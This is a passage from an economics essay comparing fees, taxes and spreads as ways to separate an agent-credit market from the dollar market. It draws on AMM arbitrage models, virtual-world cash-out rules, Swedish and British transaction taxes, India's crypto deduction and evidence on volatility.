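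The pool's price changes only when somebody trades. If credits become more valuable elsewhere, the program keeps selling them at the old price until arbitrageurs have bought enough to correct it. The arbitrageurs' profit is a loss to the people who put money into the pool. A percentage fee on each trade reduces this loss by making small price gaps unprofitable to close.

Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees*, worked out how often arbitrage still pays. In their model, the outside price moves randomly and arbitrageurs arrive at random moments. On a blockchain, a shared ledger that processes transactions in batches, these moments stand for the arrival of new batches. Competition makes each arbitrageur take whatever profit is available at once, and she trades until the gap has shrunk to the size of the fee. The chance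 that she finds a profitable trade when she arrives is

1 / (1 + γ√(2λ)/σ),

where γ is the fee, λ the average number of arrivals per day and σ the daily volatility, a measure of how much the outside price typically moves in a day. The fraction γ√(2λ)/σ compares the fee with a typical price movement between arrivals. If the fee is large by comparison, the price will seldom have moved far enough to make a trade worthwhile.

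If the fee is 0.3 per cent, volatility is 5 per cent a day and there is one arrival every 12 seconds, there are 7,200 arrivals a day, and √(2 × 7,200) is 120. Multiplying 120 by 0.003 and dividing by 0.05 gives 7.2, so the chance is 1/(1 + 7.2), or about 12 per cent. The table below also shows the typical gap between the pool's price and the outside price (its standard deviation) and the arbitrageurs' approximate profit from a pool worth $1 million, both calculated with other formulas from the same paper.

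| Fee | Arrivals that find a profitable trade | Typical price gap | Arbitrage profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.06% | $313 |
| 0.1% | 29% | 0.09% | $92 |
| 0.3% | 12% | 0.20% | $38 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.60% | $13 |

Most of the profit that arbitrageurs lose goes to the pool's owners. With a fee of 0.3 per cent, the owners collect about $274 of the $313 in fees. The fee makes the pool's price less accurate, though the gap from the outside price is still small. Any large change in the outside price still reaches the pool, less 0.3 per cent, as soon as the next arbitrageur arrives, so the 12 per cent does not measure how closely the two prices are linked.

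Faster trading increases the owners' share. If arbitrageurs arrive every 50 milliseconds, a more likely speed for AI agents, fewer than 1 per cent of them find a profitable trade, and nearly all of the $313 goes to the owners. The typical gap falls only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.17 per cent. With fast agents, a gateway's operator would therefore earn more from the fee without weakening the link between prices. The model is of little use for studying shocks that travel outwards, because it assumes that arbitrage never moves the outside price.

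The formula also shows why a designer might want the fee to rise with volatility. If volatility doubles to 10 per cent a day and the fee stays at 0.3 per cent, the share of arrivals that find a profitable trade rises from 12 to 22 per cent, and arbitrage profit rises from $38 to about $272 a day. Doubling the fee to 0.6 per cent would return the share to 12 per cent and cut the profit to about $152 a day.

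*Optimal Dynamic Fees for Automated Market Makers* (2026) finds that the best fee should change only when volatility does. In *Optimal Dynamic Fees in Automated Market Makers*, Baggiani, Herdegen and Sánchez-Betancourt (2025) find that a pool does best by sometimes charging a high fee to deter arbitrageurs and sometimes a low one to attract people who trade for other reasons. In their model, a simple fee that follows the outside price and the amounts in the pool comes close to the best one, and deeper pools charge less.

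These designs are meant to protect the pool's income, so they don't show which fee would best insulate one market from another. A fee tied to volatility rises in a crisis, as Spahn's surcharge does, but fees of this size would still block only small shocks.

### Currencies that are hard to cash out

Virtual worlds have long charged people to withdraw their money. Users of Second Life make and sell clothes, buildings and other virtual goods for Linden dollars, which they can sell for US dollars on an exchange called the LindeX. To withdraw the US dollars, they pay Linden Lab a fee of 5 per cent, with a minimum of $3 and a maximum of $500. Because of the minimum, someone who withdraws $20 pays 15 per cent. The maximum makes practically no difference, because nobody can withdraw more than $9,999 at a time.

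Because of the withdrawal fee, a designer who could earn $100 by selling her work elsewhere needs about $105 worth of Linden dollars to do equally well in Second Life, ignoring other fees. Her prices there can therefore stay about 5 per cent higher than outside. She can avoid the fee by leaving the money in her account and spending it on virtual land or more Linden dollars, so people who trade back and forth pay it only when they finally withdraw. Linden Lab's *Updates to LindeX and Credit Processing Fees* reports that users had withdrawn $60 million in the previous year. A 5 per cent fee on that amount would come to about $3 million.

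Withdrawals also usually take five to ten business days. According to Modemworld's *An Update from Linden Lab* (2025), Linden Lab had moved to immediate payment, but this attracted fraud that the company was too slow to catch, so it wanted to improve account security before speeding up payments again. The delay hurts arbitrageurs, who cannot use the money while they wait.

The games platform Roblox restricts withdrawals much more tightly. Its creators exchanged their earnings in Robux, the platform's currency, for over $1.5 billion in 2025, according to Roblox (2026). They need at least 30,000 Robux to cash out, can do so only once a month, and normally receive $0.0038 per Robux, or $114 for the minimum amount. Roblox pays out only on Robux that people earn by making things or attracting players, not on Robux they have bought, received as a transfer or made by reselling items. Arbitrageurs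 therefore cannot cash out through official channels, but producers can, and they can still respond to high prices on the platform by making more.

Since June 2026, Roblox has also had a dual exchange rate. It pays $0.0054 per Robux, 42 per cent more than its standard rate, for certain spending by American adults in eligible games, so 30,000 of these Robux are worth $162. As in South Africa, the gap gives people a reason to disguise one kind of transaction as another, such as by having a child play on an adult's account. Roblox requires players to verify their age with a face scan or an identity document before their spending qualifies for the higher rate.

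When Roblox raised its standard rate from $0.0035 in September 2025, Robux that creators had already earned still converted at the old rate. Creators who expected the increase therefore gained nothing by delaying their withdrawals. A gateway could use the same rule when it raises an exit charge, so that people with existing balances have no reason to hurry to withdraw before the change.

The restrictions also give players a reason to trade outside official channels. A player with more Robux than she wants has no official way to sell them, so she gains from almost any private offer, and the buyer gains if he pays less than the official price. These deals narrow the gap between what buyers pay for Robux and what sellers receive, but it is unclear by how much, because reliable prices for private sales are hard to find. Roblox can refuse to pay creators who try to sell Robux outside its program,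 which makes private deals riskier and probably keeps some of the gap open.

### Tax, deposit and spread compared

The last column of the table shows the cost to someone who brings money in, does nothing wrong and takes it out a year later. The costs are based on a tax of 1 per cent each way, a 30 per cent deposit held for one year at 6 per cent interest, and a gateway that sells credits at $1.01 and buys them at $0.99.

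| Instrument | Who collects | Direction charged | How fast it can change | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | A government, or the gateway on its behalf | Entry, exit or both | Usually slowly, by political decision | $1.99 per $100 brought in |
| Deposit | A central bank or operator, which returns the deposit but keeps the interest | Entry, in Chile's case | Within months; Chile revised its rule four times in 1992 | $2.57 per $100 of usable money, and more for those who borrow at higher rates |
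| Spread | The gateway's operator | Entry, exit or both, depending on where the two rates are set | The same day | $1.98 per $100 brought in |

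## Deciding what to tax: Sweden and Britain compared

Whoever levies a charge on trades has to collect it at some step, such as hiring a broker, registering a new owner or changing money. The choice of step can matter more than the rate. Sweden and Britain both taxed share trading in the late 1980s. In Sweden, buying a share and later selling it cost 2 per cent in tax, but by 1990 a group of large American institutions paid only about an eighth of that. In Britain the same two trades cost 0.5 per cent, and the group paid nearly all of it. Neither country taxed conversions between two markets, but their experience shows how traders avoid a charge and when they can't.

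### Sweden's tax on brokers

According to *Throwing sand in the gears*, by the Swedish central bank economists Barr and Sellin, Sweden taxed share purchases at 0.3 per cent from 1908 until the end of 1978, partly to discourage speculation. A new tax began on 1 January 1984. The buyer and the seller each paid 0.5 per cent of the trade's value, so buying shares and later selling them cost 1 per cent in tax.

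Sweden's tax applied only when a registered Swedish broker took part, according to Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*. The exception was for investors who dealt directly with one another, who paid if their trades came to more than 500,000 kronor in a year. Gifts and bequests of shares were exempt.

Brokers were the target partly because of their high pay. Campbell and Froot report that the tax's supporters in the Labour party did not object to trading itself but disliked seeing bright young people earn so much for work that seemed unproductive. Barr and Sellin give the government's need for revenue as the main reason for the tax. They add that the usual argument for such taxes, that they might reduce price volatility, played little part in the public debate.

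Sweden doubled the rate in July 1986, to 1 per cent for each side of a trade, and extended the tax to bonds and other debt on 1 January 1989. It ended the tax on debt on 15 April 1990, halved the tax on shares on 1 January 1991 and abolished it on 1 December that year.

The two accounts agree on those dates but not on some others. Campbell and Froot include share options in the original 1984 tax, whereas Barr and Sellin say that options came to the Swedish market later and became taxable in July 1986. Dealers trading with one another were exempt at first and later paid half the normal rate, starting in early 1987 according to Campbell and Froot and in January 1989 according to Barr and Sellin. This second difference affects how to read the migration figures, which start in 1988, because if dealers began to pay only in 1989, their tax may explain some of the trading that left Stockholm that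 year.

### How much share trading left Stockholm

Campbell and Froot obtained figures for trading in large Swedish companies in Stockholm, London and New York. The table shows the percentage of that trading that took place in Stockholm. The second row covers only unrestricted shares, which foreigners were allowed to own.

| Stockholm's share of trading | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
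| All shares | 61% | 57% | 56% | 52% | 56% |
| Unrestricted shares | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 50% |

Stockholm's share of trading fell or held steady each year until 1991, then partly recovered once the tax had gone. The recovery was larger for unrestricted shares, which fits the idea that foreigners had moved their trading abroad while Swedes had mostly traded less. A Swede who wanted to avoid the tax had to set up a home or company abroad, and the government taxed money moved there at three times the round-trip rate. At the 2 per cent rate, this was a single charge of 6 per cent, worth paying only for someone who expected to make more than three round trips.

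Popular accounts describe a larger move to London. *Financial Transactions Taxes*, a Canadian background paper, states that 60 per cent of trading in the 11 most active share classes moved there after the 1986 announcement. Because these classes made up half of all Swedish share trading, this was 30 per cent of the total, and the paper puts the share at more than 50 per cent by 1990. A version of the 1990 claim goes back to the economist Steven Umlauf. Swan and Westerholm report in *The Impact of Transaction Costs on Turnover and Asset Prices* that he estimated about 50 per cent of trading went through London by that year.

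In the table, 44 per cent of trading took place abroad in 1990, or 58 per cent for unrestricted shares. So "over half" is right for the shares that foreigners could buy but too high for the average company. However, the averages appear to count every company equally. The 1988 figure of 61 per cent is the simple mean of 13 companies, and Ericsson, the most heavily traded, did only 27 per cent of its trading in Stockholm that year. If companies were weighted by the value of their trading, Stockholm's share would probably be lower, and the popular figure may be roughly right.

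The word "moved" is harder to defend. Without data from before 1988, these figures can't show how much Swedish trading London already had when the tax began in 1984 or when it doubled in 1986. *Financial Transactions Taxes* reports that London also had about a third of trading in French and German public companies, and 22 per cent of trading in Swiss companies by 1993. The comparison is imperfect because these countries also taxed share trading, at lower rates, but it suggests that some of Ericsson's trading would have gone to London even without the Swedish tax. The small recovery in 1992 also suggests this, unless traders who have settled in a new market are slow to come back.

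Better evidence comes from Frank Russell Securities, which kept records of what large American institutions spent on trading. In 1987 these institutions paid 1.36 per cent in tax on a round trip in Swedish shares, or 68 per cent of the statutory 2 per cent. By 1990 they were paying 0.26 per cent, or 13 per cent of the unchanged statutory rate, because they had stopped using Swedish brokers or were trading in London and New York. Campbell and Froot found little sign that the tax made the institutions trade Swedish shares less often.

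The delay lasted three years because brokers outside Sweden needed time to build up staff and expertise in Swedish shares. Someone evaluating the tax at the end of 1987 would have found that foreigners were paying two thirds of it, and might have called it a success.

Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, also found that much of the trading moved to London after the 1986 tax increase, and that share prices became no steadier. Barr and Sellin add that trading fell most in the shares of small and medium-sized companies. Foreign brokers had less reason to deal in these shares, so companies with no market abroad were left with a thinner market in Sweden.

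### A small tax on bonds

The tax on debt followed well-publicised losses. In early 1987 the city of Stockholm lost 450 million kronor on interest-rate futures and options, and the insurance company Folksam lost 300 million. Stig Malm, who chaired both Folksam and the trade union council, proposed a tax to shrink a market he considered socially worthless.

The buyer and seller each paid a small tax of between 0.0005 and 0.015 per cent, depending on how long the debt had left to run. The top rate for a round trip, on bonds with at least five years left, was therefore 0.03 per cent. Many accounts give 0.003 per cent, which is ten times too low. Campbell and Froot mention a maximum of fifteen basis points, or 0.15 per cent, but their own figure for a round trip in long bonds is three basis points, or 0.03 per cent.

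Even so, in the first week of the tax, bond trading was about 85 per cent below its average for the summer of 1987, and futures trading was about 98 per cent below. Trading in short-term government bills, which were taxed at a lower rate, was down only about 20 per cent. Options trading almost disappeared, and one of Sweden's two options exchanges had to close.

These percentages compare January 1989 with a period before Malm's proposal, and much of the fall in futures came in between, as traders prepared for the tax. Campbell and Froot suggest that investors who need to sell quickly will leave a market they expect to become thin, which makes it thin sooner. Yearly turnover fell less sharply. Barr and Sellin report that money-market turnover fell by 70 per cent, from 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989.

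The finance ministry expected the tax on debt to raise 1,500 million kronor a year, but it raised 80 million in 1989 and averaged about 50 million a year. The forecast itself looks doubtful, though critics usually blame avoidance for the whole shortfall. Taxing all of the 1988 turnover at the top rate of 0.03 per cent would have raised 525 million. Unless the ministry was counting on a great deal of futures trading outside that total, the tax could not have raised 1,500 million even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

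The tax on shares raised 4,000 million kronor in 1988, according to *Financial Transactions Taxes*, but revenue from capital gains tax fell by almost as much. Investors sold less often, so they realised fewer taxable gains, and they could deduct the transaction tax from the gains tax they owed.

Bond traders mostly stayed in Sweden and switched to things that the tax did not cover:

- Debentures, a type of bond, were exempt, and trading in them increased.
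- Variable-rate notes, whose interest resets every three months, changed hands directly between investors, without a broker and so without tax.
- Forward-rate agreements, private contracts that fix an interest rate in advance, replaced futures, which do the same job on an exchange. By mid-1989 dealers had standardised these agreements to the same dates as the futures.

Share traders had no such option at home. Someone who wants to own part of Volvo has to buy Volvo shares, but can buy them through a London broker instead of a Stockholm one. A bond's return, by contrast, depends mainly on interest rates, and dozens of contracts can deliver the same exposure. Campbell and Froot found no barrier to trading krona bonds abroad and thought trading might have moved there if the tax had lasted. It didn't move because switching contracts at home was cheaper still.

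### Britain's tax on the share register

British stamp duty began as a tax on the official stamp that made a transfer of ownership legally valid. The rate was last at its peak of 2 per cent from 1974 to 1984, and was cut to 0.5 per cent in October 1986. Only the buyer pays. The duty is charged on registering the new owner of a British company's shares, so it applies whether the broker is in London or Tokyo. In 1986 the government added a "reserve tax" at the same rate to cover investors who bought and resold shares before registering their ownership.

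The same American institutions that escaped most of the Swedish tax paid close to the full 0.5 per cent duty in Britain each year from 1987 to 1992. Their payments support Campbell and Froot's account of a narrow exception, in which the authorities did not try to collect the reserve tax on trades between two foreigners. Some other accounts, including *Financial Transactions Taxes*, state more broadly that the duty spares non-residents. In the year to spring 1993 the duty raised £830 million, a little under 0.4 per cent of trading in British shares on the London Stock Exchange. Exemptions for charities and for dealers who keep the market supplied accounted for much of the difference from 0.5 per cent.

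A tax on registration gives people a reason to trade without registering. An investor can leave her shares in the name of a bank or other nominee, and if the buyer uses the same nominee, the registered owner doesn't change. The most popular arrangement of this kind was the American depositary receipt, which investors in New York can trade repeatedly without paying duty.

Britain charged 1.5 per cent, three times the normal rate, on moving a share into such an arrangement. This is less than the total tax at 0.5 per cent per purchase if the receipt changes hands more than three times. Spread over ten purchases, the charge works out at 0.15 per cent each, and over thirty, 0.05 per cent. It therefore put off occasional traders but did little to stop frequent ones, although the later buyers who benefit are usually not the person who paid to create the receipt. In the second half of 1992, receipts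 accounted for 16 per cent of all trading in British companies' shares and receipts in London and New York.

The triple charge also allowed London and New York prices to diverge, though only in one direction, like Brazil's tax on entry. A receipt could sell for up to about 1.5 per cent more than the share before anyone could profit by creating new receipts.

Investors could also avoid the duty by using derivatives. Buyers of futures on British shares paid no duty, and buyers of options paid only if they exercised them. In 1992, trading in futures on the FTSE 100, the main index of large British companies, grew by 52 per cent, and trading in options on the index grew by 37 per cent. The duty may have contributed to this growth, but derivatives were popular for other reasons too, and trading in options on individual British shares fell by 4 per cent that year. Coelho, writing about such taxes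 in general, calls contracts for difference the most notorious way around them. Under these contracts, a dealer pays the customer any rise in a share's price and collects any fall, so the customer never owns the share.

Because of these leaks, the payments by American institutions make the duty look somewhat more effective than it was. The Russell records left out depositary receipts and derivatives, so an institution that replaced its British shares with receipts disappeared from the sample instead of appearing as one that paid less. The Swedish records captured more of the avoidance, because investors who went to a London broker were still trading the same shares.

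Some investors traded less. In 1992 London's share trading, relative to the value of the companies listed there, was 62 per cent of the American level. Stamp duty made up about half the cost of trading British shares, so the tax is a plausible reason for the gap, though the two markets also differed in other ways.

The British government announced in 1990 that it would abolish the duty once the stock exchange had a new electronic settlement system, Taurus. The exchange abandoned Taurus in 1993, and buyers of British shares were still paying the duty, at 0.5 per cent, in 2025.

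### Same payoff or same resource

Campbell and Froot looked for a principle that could tell a government which transactions to tax and at what rate. They considered two:

- Transactions that produce the same payoff should bear the same tax.
- Transactions that use the same resources should bear the same tax.

No set of tax rates can satisfy the payoff principle, although it seems fairer and would close the routes that Swedish bond traders used. An investor can reproduce an option's payoff by repeatedly trading the underlying share, or a share's payoff by repeatedly trading options. The two methods require different numbers of trades, so a tax on each trade adds up to different amounts.

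Suppose buyers of shares pay 0.5 per cent, and buyers of options pay 0.5 per cent of the value of the shares covered. An investor who wants to gain or lose with a share for a year can buy it once and pay 0.5 per cent. If she uses three-month options, she has to buy four times and pays 2 per cent. Cutting the option rate to 0.125 per cent would make her two costs equal. But another investor only wants protection against a fall over the next three months. He can get it with one option, which now costs him 0.125 per cent in tax. To get the same protection by trading, he would have to sell shares as the price falls and buy them back as it rises. If those purchases add up to twice his holding, he pays 1 per cent. A rate that is right for her makes options far too cheap for him. (The rates and quantities are invented, but the difficulty is general.)

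Taxing the price of a contract instead of the shares behind it does not help. A futures contract costs nothing when the parties sign it, so a tax set as a percentage of its price is zero. Dealers can also redesign an option so that it costs less and its price moves more with the share price.

The resource principle is easier to apply, because officials only have to observe whether somebody used a broker, changed a register or paid a commission. Japan charged a 3 per cent sales tax on brokers' commissions. But such a tax mainly discourages people from using the taxed resource. Sweden's tax hurt Swedish brokers, roughly as some of its supporters had wanted, but Campbell and Froot remark that nobody has called it a success for that reason.

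A transaction tax is easier to avoid when a trade can do without the taxed resource. Volvo shares could be traded without a Swedish broker, but trading a British company's shares required the British register or a nominee arrangement that Britain could charge for separately. At a gateway between agent credits and dollars, the taxed resource is conversion. Traders who keep balances in both currencies can convert less often, much as British investors reduced registrations by leaving their shares with one nominee. If a second gateway opens, traders can replace conversion at the first as easily as they replaced Stockholm brokers.

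### The cheapest route sets the wedge

A charge can't cost a trader more than her cheapest way of avoiding it. If t is the charge and r is the cost of the cheapest alternative, both as a percentage of the amount traded, then

effective wedge = the smaller of t and r.

The cost r has to include everything that makes the alternative worse, such as a foreign broker's fee, a wider gap between buying and selling prices, the risk that a substitute contract behaves differently, and the chance of a fine if the route is illegal. This cost can be very small. Sweden's tax on bonds was at most 0.03 per cent per round trip, and most traders still found a cheaper alternative.

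If a gateway charges 1 per cent and another route costs 0.3 per cent, prices inside and outside the sandbox can differ by about 0.3 per cent before arbitrage becomes profitable. Raising the gateway's charge to 2 per cent would not widen that gap and would only drive more people to the other route. To widen the gap, the operator has to make the other route more expensive, as Britain did with its triple-rate charge on depositary receipts.

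The cost of a route often includes a fixed part. René Stulz, an economist who published a comment on Campbell and Froot, notes that drawing up a private derivative contract costs about the same for a large holding as for a small one, so large investors avoid a transaction tax and small ones pay it. With a fixed cost F, a running cost of v per cent and a total amount V to be traded,

r = v + 100 × F/V.

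Suppose the gateway charges 1 per cent, and an alternative costs $5,000 to set up and 0.1 per cent to use. The alternative is cheaper for anyone who plans to move more than about $556,000. A trader moving $10 million through it would pay 0.15 per cent in total, but one moving $100,000 would pay 5.1 per cent and so would stay with the gateway.

Revenue can therefore be a misleading measure of how well a charge keeps the two prices apart, because it depends on how many people pay, and the trader with the lowest costs determines how far the prices can diverge. If nine tenths of users pay the full 1 per cent and one well-funded arbitrageur has a route that costs 0.15 per cent, the operator still earns a good income from the charge, but the two prices stay within about 0.15 per cent of each other.

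Alternatives also get cheaper with time, so the cost of avoiding a charge in its first year is a poor guide to the cost in its fifth. The fixed cost of building an alternative is easier to recover when a lot of trading bears the charge, so a successful tax on a big market encourages people to build ways around it. Campbell and Froot cite the economist Edward Kane's general point that people find many more substitutes in the long run than in the short run.

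The available routes also distort forecasts of how much trading a charge will deter. Economists usually express the response as an elasticity, the percentage by which trading falls when the cost of trading rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is e,

share of taxed trading that remains = (old cost / new cost)^e.

Several studies of Britain, Sweden and other countries put e between about 1 and 1.7. Campbell and Froot apply these values to a proposed American tax of 0.5 per cent. Large American investors were paying about 0.3 per cent to trade shares, so the tax would have raised their cost to 0.8 per cent. Taxed trading would have fallen by 62 per cent if e is 1 and by 81 per cent if it is 1.7. This reduces a popular revenue forecast of $10 billion to about $4 billion in the first case and $2 billion in the second.

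They trust these numbers only for rough calculations. The best-known British study started with 37 coefficients and only 83 observations, which makes it easy to find patterns that are not there. More importantly, the studies measured trading only in the taxed market, so a trade that moved elsewhere looks the same in their data as one that never took place. An elasticity from a country with easy alternatives will be too high for a country without them. It is also weak evidence of whether the charge reduced trading overall, which is what matters to someone who wants less speculation.

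### India's deduction on crypto trades

Since July 2022 India has required a deduction of 1 per cent from payments for cryptocurrencies and similar assets. The Income Tax Department sets the exemption threshold at 50,000 rupees for most individuals without a large business and 10,000 rupees for other payers. A separate 30 per cent tax on gains took effect in April 2022, and traders may not subtract their losses from the taxable gains.

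The 1 per cent is an advance payment of income tax, and the government refunds any excess when the trader files her return, so it resembles Chile's deposit more than Sweden's tax. If she waits a year for a refund and could have earned 10 per cent on the money, each sale costs her about 0.1 per cent. But the deductions add up, and a trader who sells her whole balance and reinvests it 69 times will have half her money with the tax department, even if she has made no profit. Business Today's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports data from the tax-software firm KoinX showing that fewer than 5 per cent of traders bore 87 per cent of the deductions. The charge is light for occasional investors but severe for the frequent traders who do most of the business, including any arbitrageurs.

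Indian exchanges deduct the tax, but most foreign ones do not. In *Impact Assessment of Tax Deducted at Source*, written for the Esya Centre, a New Delhi think tank, Gautam (2023) estimated that Indians did more than 90 per cent of their crypto trading on foreign platforms in the tax's first year or so. Taxindiaonline's *Taxation of Digital Assets in India* (2025) put the Indian exchanges' share at 8 to 10 per cent. According to Asianet Newsable's *India Tax Framework Drives Massive Virtual Digital Asset Capital Flight*, the second edition put it at 5.4 per cent for the year to March 2026, with 514 billion rupees of trading at home and about 9 trillion abroad.

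Indian exchanges want a lower rate, and they contributed to this research. Gautam thanks their trade body, the Bharat Web3 Association, for help with a survey of exchange executives. Kumar (2024), in *Crypto industry body requests reduction in TDS to 0.01% in Budget*, reported that the association had asked the government to cut the deduction to 0.01 per cent, the same figure Gautam recommends. The Taxindiaonline study used data from CoinDCX, a large Indian exchange, and Singh (2025), in *Indian Crypto Tax Rules Push 90% Trading Offshore, Costing Government Billions*, describes it as "CoinDCX-backed". The study also recommends a lower rate, between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent.

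The figures for domestic trading are fairly reliable because tax receipts confirm them. Business News This Week's *Same Asset, Different Rules* (2026) reports that Parliament was told the deduction raised 5.1 billion rupees in the year to March 2025. At 1 per cent, that implies about 512 billion rupees of taxed trades. The deduction had raised 2.2 billion rupees in its first nine months and 3.6 billion in the following year, so taxed trading has grown since 2022, although its estimated share has shrunk.

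The foreign figures are much less reliable. Gautam took the daily volume of Indian trading on Binance, the largest foreign exchange, and multiplied it by 1.67 because Binance had about 60 per cent of Indian visits to foreign exchanges' websites. He then applied that daily figure to the whole period since July 2022. He had no comparable data from before the deduction, a gap that also weakens the Swedish figures.

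Another problem is that his statistical test exaggerates the effect when users move from Indian exchanges to foreign ones. It compares Indians' use of the two before and after the change, so if 10 users out of 100 move, the Indian group loses 10, the comparison group gains 10, and the test shows a gap of 20.

It is still hard to doubt that trading moved abroad. Business News This Week, which clearly favours the Indian exchanges, puts their share at roughly 60 per cent before 2022. Even if the latest estimate of foreign trading were five times too high, their share would now be only about 22 per cent. It is less certain how much of this fall is due to the 1 per cent deduction. A trader who goes abroad may also hide her gains from the 30 per cent tax, which could easily be worth more to a profitable trader than avoiding a refundable deduction.

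Blocking foreign exchanges has not brought trading back to India. India began blocking nine of them in January 2024, yet Taxindiaonline found that visits to them from India later rose by 57 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for Indian platforms. In October 2025 the authorities acted against 25 platforms. Traffic to those sites fell, but users moved to other foreign platforms where Indians trade directly with one another.

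The rate was still 1 per cent in 2026. Kumar's *Budget 2026 and crypto tax* reports that the year's budget added penalties for exchanges that report late or inaccurately. A new income tax law kept the deduction. The law requires whoever is responsible for paying the seller to deduct the tax. Foreign platforms argue that they are not responsible for paying the seller, because the buyer sends rupees straight to the seller's bank account and the platform only holds the crypto until the money arrives. India's law taxes every payment to a resident, as Britain's taxes every registration, but in practice India collects the tax only when an Indian exchange takes part.

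Business News This Week proposes treating the platform as the payer, as India has done with foreign online shops since 2020. That would remove the legal argument. A platform with no staff or assets in India could still ignore the rule, and more than 45 foreign exchanges already serve Indian customers without registering.

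## Checking what the charge does to the taxed market

A trader who cannot cheaply avoid a charge has to pay it or trade less, and either choice affects the people she trades with. Supporters of transaction taxes expect the remaining trade to be calmer, while opponents expect a thinner market in which each order moves the price further. In *Taxing Financial Transactions*, a survey for the International Monetary Fund, Matheson (2011) found predictable effects on trading volume and on the value of the taxed assets, but described the effects on volatility as "not well understood".

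### Which traders leave

In 1989 the economists Lawrence and Victoria Summers made a well-known case for taxing share trades, which Barr and Sellin summarise. Some investors buy a share when it looks cheap compared with the company's prospects and sell when it looks expensive, which steadies the price. Others buy because the price is rising and sell because it is falling, which makes price swings larger. This second group includes investors who sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. Summers and Summers assumed that a tax would discourage the second group more than the first, so that prices would be set by investors who look at value.

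Some evidence supports the premise that trading itself moves prices. Barr and Sellin cite a 1987 study by French and Roll of a period when stock markets closed on Wednesdays. Prices varied only about half as much as usual between Tuesday and Thursday, although companies presumably produced as much news as on other Wednesdays.

It is harder to show that a tax removes the right traders. A tax on each trade costs frequent traders the most, including dealers, who buy from anyone in a hurry to sell and soon resell. A dealer might buy shares at 99.9 and sell them at 100.1. With a 0.5 per cent tax on each of her trades, she has to buy at about 99.4 and sell at about 100.6 to earn the same. The price can then jump by 1.2 from one trade to the next instead of 0.2, even if nobody has changed their mind about the company.

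Opponents of the tax argue that volatility may come from too little short-term trading. They point to art, antiques and property, where trades are rare and prices swing widely. Summers and Summers accepted that a market needs liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much, but replied that once a market has enough, more does not make prices steadier. This is a reasonable defence of a tax on a large stock exchange, but a much weaker one for a tax on a new agent market with few traders.

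In 1991, Paul Kupiec, an economist at the Federal Reserve, modeled a market in which rational investors trade alongside "noise traders", who act on something other than an asset's value. In the model, a transaction tax made prices more volatile and brought them no closer to value. Kupiec concluded that excessive trading is a symptom of an inefficient market, so taxing it does not address the cause. Other models give the opposite result, so answering the question requires evidence.

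### Volatility in Sweden

Sweden introduced, doubled, halved and abolished its share tax within eight years, so economists have several changes to study. Umlauf found that share prices became more volatile after the tax began in 1984, according to a review of the evidence in *Market versus Residence Principle* (Huber, Kirchler and colleagues, 2017). Pellizzari and Westerhoff (*Some effects of transaction taxes under different microstructures*, 2009) caution that Umlauf studied a tax of 2 per cent, a rate that hardly anyone would now recommend.

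Barr and Sellin used a longer record, with weekly share prices from 1970 to 1995 and daily ones from 1975. They estimated a GARCH model, which allows for the tendency of turbulent days to follow one another. It predicts today's variance (the square of volatility) from the recent past and, in this version, from the tax:

h = ω + α × (yesterday's surprise)² + β × (yesterday's predicted variance) + θ × (tax rate).

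If θ is positive, the tax makes prices more volatile. For shares, Barr and Sellin added a separate term for the tax on dealers.

Barr and Sellin's first estimates, from daily data, showed that the tax on shares significantly increased volatility. But these estimates assumed that price surprises follow a normal distribution, which treats very large movements as almost impossible, so a few days of extreme movement can look like an effect of the tax. When they switched to a distribution that allows for such days, the effect was no longer statistically significant. For six-month government bills, the tax at first appeared to reduce volatility, but that effect also lost significance under the new distribution. They concluded that there was no evidence of an effect in either market.

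That is not evidence that the tax had no effect. In their weekly estimates for shares, θ is 0.029 with a standard error of 0.057. With the other coefficients held fixed, these estimates imply weekly volatility of about 2.2 per cent without a tax and 2.4 per cent with the 2 per cent tax, but the 95 per cent range for the second figure runs from about 1.5 to 3.1 per cent. The tax could therefore have reduced volatility by a third or increased it by almost 40 per cent without this test detecting the change.

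Barr and Sellin also left out the stock market crash of 1987, which happened while the tax was at its highest. Excluding the crash is sensible if the tax did not contribute to it, but doing so lowers the measured volatility of the taxed years. Their share index gives most weight to large companies, whose shares also traded in London. Untaxed trading there may have kept Stockholm's prices stable. Small companies had no such support and lost the most trading, but they barely affect the index.

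### Two markets in a laboratory

Nobody can observe what Stockholm's prices would have been without the tax, but experimenters can run the same small market with and without one. Huber and colleagues did this with 480 students at the University of Innsbruck, in 48 sessions of ten people. The students traded one asset in two markets, Left and Right, shown side by side on one screen. They could buy in one and sell in the other, so arbitrage was possible.

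The asset was worth 40 units of play money at first, and its value then changed at random, typically by about 10 per cent a period. Each student saw only an estimate of this value, with a typical error of 5 per cent. At the end, the experimenters bought the assets back at their true value and paid the students in euros. A session had eight trading periods of four minutes each. A tax of 0.1 per cent applied in either the first four periods or the last four, and the students did not know in advance that it would be introduced or removed.

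In one version, the tax applied to every trade in Left. In another, it applied to the half of the students who were Left's "residents", whichever market they traded in. A third version combined the two, much like a tax that 11 European Union countries were planning. The table shows the average results. Volatility is scaled so that sessions can be compared, and price error is the average distance between the market price and the asset's true value.

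| Who paid | Measure | No tax | Left, during the tax | Right, during the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone trading in Left | Volatility | 0.94 | 1.23 | 0.90 |
| | Price error | 8.2% | 11.1% | 7.9% |
| Left's residents, in both markets | Volatility | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| | Price error | 9.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Both groups | Volatility | 0.92 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| | Price error | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.1% |

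When the tax applied to all trades in Left, about three quarters of its trading moved to Right. The tax was tiny compared with the price errors, but traders could avoid it at no cost because both markets were on the same screen. Standing offers to buy or sell at a stated price also became much scarcer in Left, so each trade tended to move the price more.

Volatility in Left rose by 31 per cent over the untaxed periods, but this increase could be due to chance, as could the increase in Left's price error. Huber and colleagues describe the rise in volatility as significant, but their test shows only that volatility was significantly higher in Left than in Right during the tax.

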